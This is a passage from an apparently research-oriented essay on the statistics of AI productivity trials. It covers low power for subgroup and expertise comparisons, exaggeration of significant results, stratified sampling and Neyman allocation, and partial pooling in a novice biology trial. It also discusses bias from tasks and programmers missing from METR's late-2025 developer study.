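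Multiples of the average effect are a poor basis for planning AI trials, because the average may be close to zero. The new recruits in METR's follow-up took 4% less time with AI, so an interaction half as large would be a difference of about 2%, which is too small to matter. It is better to choose the smallest difference worth knowing about and calculate the sample size from that. With chance errors like those in METR's first trial, detecting a ratio of 2 between two types of task in equal numbers takes about 100 tasks, a ratio of 1.5 about 290, a ratio of 1.25 roughly 1,000, and a ratio of 1.1 about 5,300.

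Other trials have the same difficulty. In the reproduction experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, the average speedup of 2.11x was more than five standard errors from no effect, so 50 sessions were more than enough to detect it. But the interval of roughly 1.6x to 2.8x implies that a comparison between the machine learning and social science papers would have a standard error of about 0.29 on the log scale. The speedup in one field would have to be about 2.2 times that in the other for the experiment to have 80% power to detect the difference. It could easily have missed a difference between, say, 1.7x and 2.6x.

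A trial with many participants can still have low power if the outcome is noisy. The Microsoft trial of GitHub Copilot analysed by Cui and colleagues had 1,521 developers. The approximate interval for the difference in Copilot's effect by time at the company, −15 to +67 percentage points, implies a standard error of about 21 points, so the trial had 80% power only for differences of about 59 points or more. If the true difference were the estimated 26 points, a trial like this would produce a significant result about a quarter of the time. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that experience makes no difference.

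### Why expertise is harder to study than task type

A programmer can work on familiar and unfamiliar tasks in the same month, so a trial can compare the two within one person. If AI suits that programmer unusually well, it probably helps with both types of task, and much of this advantage cancels out of the comparison. A trial of expertise has to compare different people, because nobody can be both a novice and an expert at the same work, so their individual differences remain in the comparison.

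These differences add a term to the variance of the comparison, which is the square of its standard error:

variance = (τ² + s²) × (1/J1 + 1/J2)

Here J1 and J2 are the numbers of people in the two groups. As in partial pooling, s is the standard error of one person's estimate and τ is the spread of true effects, now among people of similar expertise. Giving each person more tasks reduces only s, so the variance cannot fall below τ²(1/J1 + 1/J2).

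Suppose that τ is 0.2 and there are eight novices and eight experts. If AI made no difference on average, about two thirds of people would have true effects between 18% less time and 22% more. That much variation is plausible, though nobody has measured it well. With these numbers, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.04 × (1/8 + 1/8)) = 0.1. The table shows how slowly it approaches this limit, using the same chance error per task as before.

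| People in each group | Tasks per person | Total tasks | Standard error | Smallest detectable ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 256 | 0.184 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 0.127 | 1.43 |
| 8 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.100 | 1.32 |
| 32 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.092 | 1.29 |

A trial with 64 people and 1,024 tasks would have more power than one with 16 people and any number of tasks. If the speedup factor for novices were 1.25 times that for experts, a trial with 16 people would have at most about 61% power. The actual power would be slightly lower, because with so few people an analyst has to estimate the variation between them from the same data. The true effect then has to be about 3 standard errors from zero for 80% power, instead of 2.8.

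Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe this limit for psychology experiments in which a sample of people responds to a sample of items, such as faces or words. If each person has a separate set of items, giving each person more items raises power only up to a ceiling, which can be well below 100%. Adding people eventually raises power to 100%, because each new person also brings new items. METR's first trial had this structure, since each programmer supplied their own tasks.

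The number of people can also limit the precision of comparisons between task types, though usually less than it limits comparisons of expertise. The difference between AI's effects on familiar and unfamiliar work may vary from person to person. If its standard deviation is 0.2 and all 16 people do both types of task, the standard error cannot fall below 0.2/√16 = 0.05, half the limit for expertise. This advantage is lost if some programmers do only familiar tasks and others only unfamiliar ones, because the comparison of tasks is then also a comparison of people.

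When everyone works on the same tasks, the tasks can limit power instead. If an experiment has few items and the effect varies between them, it may not reach adequate power however many participants it has, though Judd and colleagues say many researchers assume it will. They mention a review of one area of research in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 items.

AI trials with shared tasks face the same limit. In the Copilot experiment by Peng and colleagues, everyone wrote the same HTTP server, so the sample contained only one task. Adding programmers would have made the estimated speedup for that server more precise, but it would not have shown how the speedup varies across programming tasks. The reproduction experiment had ten papers from each of the two fields. If the true speedup varied between papers in the same field with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale,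 then even with a thousand participants the experiment could not reliably detect a difference in speedup between the fields if it was smaller than a factor of about 1.46.

A study of how expertise and task type combine needs many people and many tasks. Testing whether AI's extra benefit on unfamiliar code is larger for novices than for experts means comparing two interactions, which splits the tasks into eight groups. With equal groups, the standard error is 8σ/√N, four times that of the average effect, before allowing for differences between people. A trial the size of METR's would have 80% power only if the ratio were about 2.4 or larger.

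### Returning programmers and new recruits

METR's follow-up in late 2025, which also assigned AI access at random to individual tasks, provides a real comparison between two groups of people. The ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. AI may have helped the returning programmers more, perhaps because they had gained experience with it since the first trial, but these two figures alone don't establish that.

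The comparison takes four steps:

- Converted to logarithms, the estimates are ln(0.82) = −0.198 and ln(0.96) = −0.041, a difference of 0.16.
- The intervals (−38% to +9% for the returning programmers and −15% to +9% for the new recruits) imply standard errors of 0.144 and 0.063.
- The standard error of the difference is √(0.144² + 0.063²) = 0.157.
- The difference is therefore about one standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.32.

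The speedup factor for returning programmers was about 1.17 times that for new recruits, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.59. The data don't show whether the groups differ, because the returning programmers' speedup could be 14% smaller than the new recruits' or 59% larger.

These figures hold if the published intervals already allow for variation in AI's effect between people. If they do not, and τ is 0.2, the standard error of the difference rises only to about 0.17, because chance errors on individual tasks are already large.

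The ten returning programmers, the smaller group, account for about 84% of the variance of the difference. Even if METR had recruited an unlimited number of new people, the standard error would have fallen only from 0.157 to 0.144, and the smallest detectable ratio from 1.55 to 1.50. Detecting a true ratio of 1.17 with 80% power would take nearly eight times as much data from both groups. For the returning group that would mean almost 80 people, but the first trial had only 16 programmers. METR would instead have to collect more tasks from the same people, with diminishing returns.

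There is stronger evidence of a change over time. The estimate moved from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less among those who returned, a difference of 0.37 on the log scale. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of this difference would be 0.164 and the p-value about 0.02. They are not fully independent, because the later estimate comes from ten of the sixteen people in the first trial. METR also considers the later data unreliable because some programmers and tasks were missing. Still, the comparison shows that a change from a clear slowdown to a clear speedup is just about large enough to detect with groups of this size, while the gap between −18% and −4% is too small.

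### Why significant subgroup results exaggerate

Low power raises the risk of missing real differences, and it also makes the differences that do reach significance look too large. In a small subgroup, an estimate has to be large to pass the significance test. If the true difference is modest, only estimates greatly inflated by chance will pass.

Suppose AI's speedup factor is 1.12 times as large for unfamiliar tasks as for familiar ones, a difference of 0.11 on the log scale. In a trial the size of METR's, the standard error of the difference is 0.158, so an estimate must be at least 1.96 × 0.158 = 0.31 to be significant, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.36. Any significant estimate in the right direction will therefore be nearly three times the true log difference or more.

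Gelman simulated a million estimates to find the average exaggeration among significant results. The true interaction was 0.7 standard errors, which gives the 10% power in the table above. The significant estimates averaged 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true value. In the example, the average significant result would show a ratio of about 1.47 instead of 1.12. The exaggeration falls as power rises. Significant estimates in the right direction average about 1.8 times the true effect at 29% power and about 1.1 times at 80% power.

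In the example, about 4% of significant results would be in the wrong direction, showing that AI helps more with familiar tasks. If the true difference were a fifth of the average effect, about 21% of significant results would be in the wrong direction, because a result would almost always need a large chance error to reach significance, and that error can go either way.

The estimates are not biased when researchers report all of them. If a hundred teams ran the same trial and published every result, the average estimate would be close to 1.12. The exaggeration appears when researchers, journals or readers pay attention only to the significant results. Choosing the most striking of several splits has a similar effect, even if nobody calculates a p-value.

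In a small trial, a stricter significance threshold makes this exaggeration worse. With a threshold of 0.005, fewer false differences pass, but a real one needs an even larger estimate to reach significance. In the example, the average exaggeration among significant results in the right direction would rise from about 3.5 times to 4.5. The stricter threshold works well in a trial large enough to meet it.

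For this reason, Gelman advises researchers with so little power to forget about significance and accept the uncertainty. Researchers comparing task types would then report the estimated ratio and its interval for every planned split, including those that show no clear difference. Partial pooling also reduces the exaggeration.

An exaggerated estimate can also make the next trial too small. Suppose a team reads that AI's speedup is 1.47 times as large on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones, and plans a trial with 80% power to confirm it. The team would need about 325 tasks. If the true ratio is 1.12, the team would need nearly 4,000 tasks, and a trial with 325 has only about a 12% chance of finding a significant difference in the right direction. If it finds none, readers might wrongly conclude that familiarity does not matter.

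## Sampling and trial designs that recover precision

A team that cannot afford thousands of tasks can still choose which tasks enter its trial, how to assign AI access to them and how to weight the results. It can base each choice on strata, which are classes of tasks or people defined before the trial. The three methods have similar names but do different jobs:

- Stratified sampling sets how many tasks of each type enter the trial. A team might include every scaffolding task on its participants' lists but only one in nine of their other tasks.
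- Stratified randomization balances AI access within each type. Exactly 12 of 24 scaffolding tasks get AI, instead of however many a series of coin flips happens to give.
- Reweighting takes place in the analysis. It combines the estimates for each type in the proportions of the work that the team wants to describe.

### The weighted estimate

Let b_h be the estimated effect of AI on log time in stratum h, and w_h that stratum's share of the work of interest. The estimate of the average effect and its variance are

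weighted average = sum(w_h b_h)

variance = sum(w_h² v_h), where v_h = 4σ_h² / n_h

Here n_h is the number of tasks in the stratum, half of them done with AI, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the chance error on each task. The square root of v_h is the standard error for that stratum alone.

A trial that deliberately includes extra tasks of one type needs these weights. Suppose that scaffolding makes up 10% of real tasks but half of the tasks in the trial, and that AI speeds it up by 4x and does nothing for other tasks. An unweighted regression would give an average speedup of 2x, while the weighted estimate would be 1.15x. The weighted estimate is still a geometric mean, so to find how much faster a fixed list of work would be finished, the team should convert each b_h into a speedup factor and use the harmonic formula from the first section. If scaffolding also takes 10% of the hours,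 that speedup is 1.08x.

A second team that spends half its time on scaffolding can reweight the same estimates to match its own mix of tasks, as long as AI has similar effects on its work. But reweighting can't supply an estimate for a type of task that the trial left out. *Target-Weighted Neyman Allocation* (2026) compares ways of planning an experiment when the population of interest differs from the one in the experiment.

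### Neyman's allocation rule

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule in 1934 for dividing a fixed sample between strata so that the weighted average is as precise as possible:

n_h = N × w_h σ_h / sum(w_k σ_k)

N is the total number of tasks, and the sum runs over all the strata. Types that make up more of the work get more tasks, and so do types with noisier completion times. According to the variance formula, one more task in stratum h reduces the variance by about 4w_h²σ_h²/n_h², so moving a task from a stratum where this reduction is smaller to one where it is larger lowers the total variance. Neyman's allocation is the one where no such move lowers it further.

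If all types are equally noisy, the best sample for estimating the average has the same mix as the real work. The best sample for comparing two types is different, because the variance of the comparison is v_1 + v_2, which doesn't depend on how common each type is. The best numbers of tasks are then proportional to σ_1 and σ_2, so two equally noisy types should get equal numbers, even if one is rare in practice.

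If scaffolding were noisier, with a σ of 0.9 compared with 0.6 for other tasks, the best number of scaffolding tasks out of 240 would change to 34 for the average and 144 for the comparison. If the budget is set in hours rather than tasks, the team should also divide each type's share by the square root of its average task length before rescaling.

The same rule can divide other budgets. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) uses it to decide how many items people should code by hand from each stratum, separately for treatment and control. An AI trial could use it to choose which finished tasks to send to expert graders or which screen recordings to label.

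### An example with 240 tasks

Suppose a team can time 240 tasks, 10% of its real work is scaffolding, and σ is 0.62 (the value implied by METR's published interval) for every task type. The table compares three samples. The smallest detectable ratio assumes 80% power and a 5% significance level.

| Scaffolding tasks out of 240 | Standard error, average effect | Standard error, scaffolding compared with other tasks | Smallest detectable ratio, average | Smallest detectable ratio, comparison |
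|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (proportional) | 0.080 | 0.267 | 1.25 | 2.11 |
| 60 | 0.085 | 0.185 | 1.27 | 1.68 |
| 120 (equal) | 0.103 | 0.160 | 1.33 | 1.57 |

With proportional sampling, the standard error is 1.24/√24 = 0.253 for scaffolding and 1.24/√216 = 0.084 for other tasks. The imprecise scaffolding estimate hardly affects the average, where its weight is only 0.1, but it causes most of the error in the comparison between the two types. Equal sampling gives both types a standard error of 0.113. This makes the comparison much more precise but the average less precise, because the other tasks, which have 90% of the weight, are now represented by a sample of 120 instead of 216.

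A proportional sample would need 667 tasks to match the precision of the equal sample's comparison, and an equal sample would need 394 to match the precision of the proportional sample's average. The sample with 60 scaffolding tasks is a good compromise because it achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement in the comparison, while the average loses only about a fifth of the precision it would lose under equal sampling. A team interested in both results should therefore include more of a rare type than its natural share, but that type's share of the sample can stay well below half.

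Finding the extra tasks may be harder than choosing their number. If one task in ten is scaffolding, the team would need to list about 1,200 tasks to find 120 scaffolding tasks. For 16 programmers with two-hour tasks, that is about 150 hours of work each, or nearly four weeks. The team would time all the scaffolding tasks and a random ninth of the rest. Asking participants to invent scaffolding tasks could save time, but these could be simpler than real ones, and the trial would then precisely measure the effect on invented tasks rather than on real scaffolding.

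### Unknown spreads and small pilots

Neyman's rule requires the spread of outcomes, which nobody knows before the trial. The usual remedy, described in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022), is to estimate the spread from a pilot and use the estimates in the formula. If the pilot is small, this can give worse results than ignoring the rule.

*When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) studies the use of a pilot to decide how to divide a sample between treatment and control. If task times had a standard deviation of 0.75 with AI and 0.5 without it, the split that minimizes variance would give AI 60% of the tasks, but an even split would have only 4% more variance. In simulations based on four field experiments, an even split raised the variance by at most 5.6% over the best split. Basing the split on a pilot of 30 observations raised it by an average of 72% in the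 stratified design. In six of nine simulated settings the average increase was infinite, because a pilot group in which every outcome happened to be the same would receive no further observations. Task times are rarely identical, so a speedup trial is less prone to this failure than one that counts successes, but a pilot that small would still estimate the spread of task times poorly.

Yamin proposes calculating a confidence interval for each standard deviation and applying the rule to the midpoints. With a small pilot, the intervals are wide and the split stays close to even. For most speedup trials, it seems sensible to assume equal standard deviations and use the pilot to test the instructions and timing.

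### Balancing AI access within types

In METR's trial, Becker and colleagues tried to gain precision through block randomization, a common form of stratified randomization that allows AI on a fixed number of tasks in each small block. They used it for 25 early tasks, then switched to coin flips because the programmers' task lists were too short. Excluding those 25 tasks changes the estimated slowdown from 19% to 20%. The coin flips led to an uneven split, with AI allowed on 136 tasks and not on the other 110, but this increased the variance by only about 1%.

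Uneven splits matter more within a rare type. If fair coin flips assign 24 scaffolding tasks, the split has a 15% chance of being 16 to 8 or worse, which would raise the variance of the scaffolding estimate by at least an eighth. One condition may also get harder tasks, although adjusting for forecasts removes part of that difference. Balancing within types therefore helps, but it cannot replace a larger sample of the rare type.

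A team can rarely balance assignments by task type and by person at once. If 16 programmers have 15 tasks each, and an average of 1.5 of those are scaffolding, most people have too few scaffolding tasks to divide evenly between conditions. The team can instead balance scaffolding tasks across the whole trial. Participants should commit to their tasks before learning any assignments. Otherwise, someone who has seen three assignments in a block of four can work out the last one and choose a task to suit it.

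### People, forecasts and the number of types

In METR's design, each person works in both conditions, which removes differences in general speed between people. The reproduction experiment also removed differences between tasks by comparing sessions with and without an agent on the same paper. This design is efficient, but it requires several people to do the same work, which few teams would accept for real projects. It also works only if doing one task teaches people little about the next.

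Forecasts of completion time made before randomization take little effort and work with any sampling plan. The σ of 0.62 already includes the benefit of METR's forecasts, which had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times. Raising that correlation to 0.8 would cut the number of tasks required from 240 to 135. Using past completion times or a second person's forecast might achieve some of that improvement, though nobody seems to have tested this in an AI trial.

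Recruiting more people also takes time. METR's programmers each spent up to about five hours on training, interviews and other overhead, as long as two and a half average tasks would take. Suppose a team has 680 paid hours, and AI's true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale. The team could recruit 16 people to do 300 tasks in total, or 40 people to do 240. The standard error of the average effect would be nearly the same, 0.087 with 16 people and 0.086 with 40. With 2,480 hours, however, the standard error would be 0.045 with 64 people and 1,080 tasks, compared with 0.061 with 16 people and 1,200 tasks. Extra people are therefore worth recruiting mainly in large trials and in comparisons between novices and experts.

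Each additional task type makes comparisons less precise. If a team divides 240 tasks equally among the types, the smallest detectable ratio between any two types rises from 1.57 with two types to 1.73 with three and 2.17 with six, before any correction for the number of comparisons. A team should choose two or three types for which a difference would change a decision, and fix them before the trial. It can still record finer labels if it treats those results as exploratory.

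### Partial pooling in a novice biology trial

When some task types have too few tasks for separate estimates, partial pooling also uses data from the other types to estimate their effects. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used this method after their trial turned out to have much less statistical power than planned. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together modelled a longer workflow. The main outcome was success in all three of the workflow's core tasks.

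Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% (5 of 76 people) without AI and 5.2% (4 of 77) with it. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with either a large loss or a large gain. They calculate that with so few successes, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds.

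They then fitted a model to the results from all five tasks, allowing for differences in skill between participants and in AI's effect between tasks. For the core tasks, it gave a ratio of success rates, not a speedup, of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. On the log scale, that interval is about half as wide as the one for the main outcome, an improvement that would otherwise require nearly four times as many participants. For a typical new task of this kind, the estimated ratio of success rates was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

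Some of the extra precision comes from the model's assumptions about how much AI's effect varies between tasks, and five tasks provide little data for checking those assumptions. Hong and colleagues also added the analysis after the trial. Their alternative models gave similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks. Pooling therefore helped much more with estimating the average effect than with identifying which tasks AI helps. The interval for the typical task is still consistent with no effect, though it makes a tripling of success unlikely.

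Hong and colleagues also randomized separately within the morning and afternoon sessions so that each group would have enough laboratory space, but this did little for precision. Stratified randomization improves precision only if the strata predict the outcome. In the group without AI, people with higher nonverbal reasoning scores succeeded more often at the cell culture task, so stratifying by those scores would probably have improved precision more than stratifying by session.

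Hong and colleagues looked for subgroup effects only in cell culture, because the other core tasks had too few successes. They found no significant interaction between AI access and reasoning scores, biology experience or earlier use of AI. Cell culture success was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without it. At those rates, a comparison of two equal halves of the participants would have 80% power to detect a difference in AI's effect only if its odds ratio were about 6.6 times as large in one half as in the other. The results are therefore compatible with large differences in how much AI helps different novices.

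Measuring partial progress can recover information that a pass-or-fail result discards. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results, because the same people are counted at every step and must complete the early steps to reach the later ones.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, shows the problem with such sequences. Ten novices attempted a three-day procedure in which each day's work depended on success the day before. On the first attempt, only one of the five people without AI and three of the five with it reached the third day. The researchers recommend splitting such procedures into independent segments, so that everyone attempts every segment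 even after failing an earlier one. In AI research, participants could likewise receive a working data pipeline before a timed analysis task, whether or not they had built their own.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should aim for detailed description instead of statistical power, because people and settings vary too much. That is reasonable advice for a study with ten participants, but description could not have produced the larger trial's upper limit of 2.62, which is useful to anyone worried about a very large effect.

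### The cost of a stricter standard

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for a significance level of 0.005 or below and allowing about four times the sample to test an interaction. If a trial lacks the power for its subgroup analyses, the researchers should say so. Without a better estimate, they should plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which would be a speedup of roughly 1.20x to 1.28x in a trial with METR's chance errors.

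The stricter significance level requires about 1.7 times as much data for the same 80% power. The minimum detectable effect rises from 2.80 to 3.65 standard errors, and the required sample grows with the square of that multiple, so it increases by a factor of (3.65/2.80)² = 1.70. The 240-task trial would need 407 tasks to keep its power.

Under the guidelines, detecting an average effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations takes about 330 to 590 independent observations, and detecting an interaction of the same size takes about 1,300 to 2,400, assuming groups of equal size. If scaffolding is 10% of a proportional sample, testing the interaction takes 11 times the data needed for the average, compared with four times when the groups are equal. In that case, stratified sampling saves more data than any of the other methods could.

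Few existing trials would meet this standard, and the framework has not yet had a pilot test or a systematic community review. A reasonable compromise is to apply the strict level to one or two comparisons chosen in advance and report the rest as estimates with intervals.

### Classifying the tasks

All these methods rely on correct labels, especially for rare types. Suppose a list has 24 scaffolding tasks and 216 others, and whoever labels them gets 10% of each type wrong. About 22 scaffolding tasks are labeled correctly, but about 22 other tasks are labeled as scaffolding too. Only half of the tasks in the "scaffolding" group then belong there, and the measured difference on the log scale is about half the true one. A true ratio of 2 between the speedup factors would look like 1.4. The trial would need about two and a half times as many tasks to detect this smaller difference. Halving a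 difference normally requires four times as many, but the wrong labels also enlarge the "scaffolding" group from 24 tasks to about 43.

Tasks should be classified before anyone knows which ones get AI, because otherwise the label may depend on how the work went. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to fix a data loader and gets a complete replacement might label the task scaffolding, but would have labeled it debugging without AI. METR collected its ratings of task experience before this could happen, but only for about half of the tasks. Collecting them from the start could have roughly doubled the sample for that comparison with little extra effort.

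Participants are usually the only people who can say whether a task is familiar to them. For categories such as scaffolding or debugging, having two other people independently label each written task description is safer, because participants may label a task as scaffolding because they expect AI to do it well. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring agreement between the people who grade outputs, and the same check would work for task labels. For expertise, it recommends recording participants' AI experience and testing their skill objectively before randomization.

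Tasks often span several types. Adding a new evaluation to a research project might take 50 minutes of scaffolding, 40 of debugging and 30 of design. The simplest solution is to label the task by its largest expected part, but this shrinks the measured differences between types, much as wrong labels do. Splitting it into separate tasks gives cleaner labels, but AI can then affect tasks that are supposed to be done without it. If an agent writes the scaffolding, the person who debugs it by hand is working on AI-generated code.

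A third option is to record the share of each task's time that each type of work is expected to take, and let AI's effect depend on those shares. Participants would forecast the shares before randomization, because AI can change them. Precision depends on how much the shares vary across tasks. In a 240-task trial, the standard error of the comparison would again be 0.160 if half the tasks were pure scaffolding and half contained none, but it would double to 0.320 if the scaffolding shares had a standard deviation of only 25 percentage points. A team with a long list of tasks should therefore favour those that are mostly one type when sampling for the comparison, but keep some mixed tasks so that the average still describes real work.

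The usual regression on log times can also overstate the speedup on mixed tasks. If half the time on a task goes to scaffolding that AI speeds up by 4x and the rest is unaffected, the whole task takes 62.5% of its former time, a speedup of 1.6x. A model that multiplies the log-scale scaffolding effect by one half would predict 2x. The discrepancy is small when the effects are modest, but when they are large, the analyst should add up the predicted times for the parts before taking the logarithm.

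## When the tasks and people with the largest gains are missing

No sampling plan or weighting can recover the effect of AI on tasks that participants never submit. In METR's late-2025 trial, some programmers withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most, and others declined to take part.

### METR's late-2025 trial

METR started the trial in August 2025 to update its earlier result with newer tools and a larger group, and it kept the design of the first trial. Ten of the 57 participants had also taken part in the first one. The group had a median of ten years' experience and supplied more than 800 tasks.

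Since the first trial, METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become common among open-source programmers.

In the raw estimates, returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less. In METR's February update, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider the data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect, mainly because of which people and tasks were missing.

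### Missing programmers and withheld tasks

An increasing share of programmers told METR that they would not want to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lacks the people who expect the most from the tools. In a survey, 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One withheld tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

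Lower pay made such tasks less attractive. The 18 extra hours would have earned that programmer $2,700 at the first trial's rate, but $900 at the second's. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the missing people and tasks, and the pay cut probably contributed. The pay and the tools changed together, so researchers cannot separate their effects using this trial.

Programmers withhold tasks before randomization, so the submitted tasks with AI are still comparable to those without it. The estimate is valid for those tasks and people, but it doesn't describe the programmers' work as a whole. The invented example below shows the difference.

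| Class of work (invented example) | Hours without AI | Speedup factor | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work well suited to agents | 10 | 5x | 2 |
| Ordinary changes | 15 | 1.25x | 12 |
| Familiar core code | 15 | 1x | 15 |
| All work | 40 | 1.38x | 29 |
| All work except the first class | 30 | 1.11x | 27 |

If programmers withhold all the work that suits agents, the measured speedup falls from 1.38x to 1.11x, and the largest remaining speedup is only 1.25 times the smallest, instead of five times. With chance errors like those in METR's first trial, detecting a fivefold ratio between two equally sized groups would take about 20 tasks, but detecting a ratio of 1.25 would take roughly 1,000. The trial would probably show a small average speedup and no clear differences between tasks, so readers might conclude that AI helps a little with everything.

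Programmers may also withhold only some of the tasks in a class. If they choose at random, the remaining tasks still show a 5x speedup, and reweighting restores the correct average. If they withhold the tasks that AI speeds up by 10x and submit those that it speeds up by 2x, the estimate for the class is too low, and reweighting cannot correct it. The programmer who avoided the 20-hour tasks likewise withheld the tasks with larger speedups.

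Missing people affect comparisons by expertise in the same way. METR believes it lacks data on the most active adopters of AI, who probably have the most tool experience. In its 2026 survey of technical workers, people who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. Enthusiasts may overrate their tools, but if the reports are even partly right, comparing the remaining participants by tool experience would understate the benefit of practice. The trial would also understate how much AI's effect varies from person to person, and partial pooling would then pull individual estimates too close to the average.

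### Choosing tasks before a coin flip

Some participants chose different types of tasks once they had agents. A trial captures this change only in part. Suppose a data dashboard takes one hour to build with AI and five by hand, and a programmer would spend at most two hours on it. The programmer would build it in a normal week with AI, but not without it. In the trial, AI is available only half the time, so the dashboard would take three hours on average. That is too long to be worth building, so it never enters the sample.

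The tasks in such a trial therefore fall somewhere between the work people did before AI and the work they choose with it. METR (2026) argued in a May note that the speedup should be at least as large on the newer mix of tasks as on the older one. If so, the trial's estimate is probably too low for the programmers' current work and too high for their old work.

### Distortions after the coin flip

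Other problems arose once programmers knew whether they could use AI. METR judged them less severe than the missing people and tasks, but some undermine the randomization.

Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the tasks that turn out to be longest, the average time without AI comes out too low and the trial understates the speedup. For example, suppose four tasks with the same forecast would take 1, 2, 3 and 10 hours without AI, and AI halves each time. The average is 4 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. If nobody finishes the ten-hour task without AI, that average also falls to 2 hours and the speedup disappears. Averaging the logarithms of the times reduces the problem, but AI still appears to save only 23% of the time instead of 50%. Adjusting for the forecasts cannot help, because all four are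 the same. If programmers gave up on tasks for reasons unrelated to length, the estimate would be less precise but not biased.

Programmers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting their time, because they often worked on something else while an agent was busy. This can make the estimated speedup too low or too high. Suppose two tasks would each take an hour by hand, and a programmer finishes both in one hour by switching between two agents. The true speedup is 2x. If the programmer records the full hour for each task, the estimate would show no speedup. If they record only the ten minutes spent writing prompts for each task, and forget the time spent reading output and switching, it would show 6x. The error is probably largest on tasks that an agent can do alone for long periods, so it could also distort comparisons between types of task.

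Simultaneous agents are likely to be an even bigger problem in trials of AI researchers. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once by mid-October 2026, and over 10% ran at least 16, according to a Russian news report on the company's figures, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Adding up the agents' running time does not solve the problem. OpenAI's researchers ran 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in August, but Jungco (2026) explains in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much human work they replaced.

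Some programmers also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and tests they wrote, differed when they used AI. The trial understates the speedup if they used AI to add tests they would have skipped by hand, because the time with AI then covers more work, and overstates it if they accepted worse code from AI. METR does not report which was more common, so the direction of the error is unclear.

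### Estimating the missing speedup

METR thinks AI probably sped up programmers more in early 2026 than its early-2025 estimates suggest. It bases this partly on conversations with participants, and considers the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It regards the trial's raw estimates as a likely lower bound on the true speedup because the bias probably makes them too low. Chance could still have made them too high. So could errors in timing or quality, though the missing people and tasks probably have a larger effect than those errors.

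In the reanalysis discussed earlier, TFD made a rough adjustment for the missing data and arrived at about 20% less time. The calculation takes three steps, shown here with rounded figures:

- TFD assumes that half the tasks are missing. It adds the 7-point gap between tasks with large and small predicted savings to the overall 6%, which gives 13% for the missing tasks. The average of 6% and 13% is 9.5%.
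- TFD also assumes that half the programmers are missing and that they resemble the one with the largest estimate, 25%. Adding 7 points for that group's missing tasks gives 32%, and the average of 25% and 32% is 28.5%.
- The average of 9.5% and 28.5% is 19%, close to the 20% that TFD reports.

TFD says that the method cannot truly correct for missing data, and that it deliberately used values that favor a large speedup. Even so, the result could be too low as well as too high.

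The assumption that half the tasks are missing seems high as a share of tasks, but it could be reasonable as a share of hours. METR's figure of 30% to 50% refers to programmers who withheld at least some tasks, and METR thinks that only a minority of tasks are missing. If 40% of programmers each withheld a fifth of their tasks, 8% of tasks would be missing. If those tasks took 20 hours each by hand and the others took two, they would account for 47% of the hours.

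The size of the missing gains is even less certain. TFD estimates them using the highest values in the data, but programmers withheld some tasks because they expected larger gains on them than on the tasks they submitted. TFD's highest figure, 32% less time, is a speedup of 1.47x, while the programmer who avoided 20-hour tasks expected 10x. Expectations can also be wrong, as they were in METR's first trial. People may refuse to work without AI because they dislike doing so, even if they would lose little time. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

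The table shows how much the answer depends on these two unknowns, assuming that TFD's overall estimate of 6% less time equals the saving in hours on the observed work.

| Share of hours missing | Missing work sped up 1.33x | Missing work sped up 2x | Missing work sped up 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.09x | 1.12x | 1.17x |
| 25% | 1.12x | 1.20x | 1.37x |
| 50% | 1.18x | 1.39x | 1.92x |

TFD's 20% corresponds to 1.25x, well inside this range, but nothing in the trial shows that 1.25x is more likely than 1.1x or 1.9x. A future trial could ask participants to list the tasks they withhold and forecast how long each would take by hand, which would show roughly which row applies. Finding the right column would require people to do some of those tasks without AI.

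### Shorter trials and higher pay

METR has proposed several other ways to study AI's effect, including shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that people are more willing to accept a period without AI. This could bring the high-gain tasks and the heaviest AI users back into the sample, which would help comparisons by task and by tool experience. But a short experiment can include few long tasks, and agents may save the most time on those.

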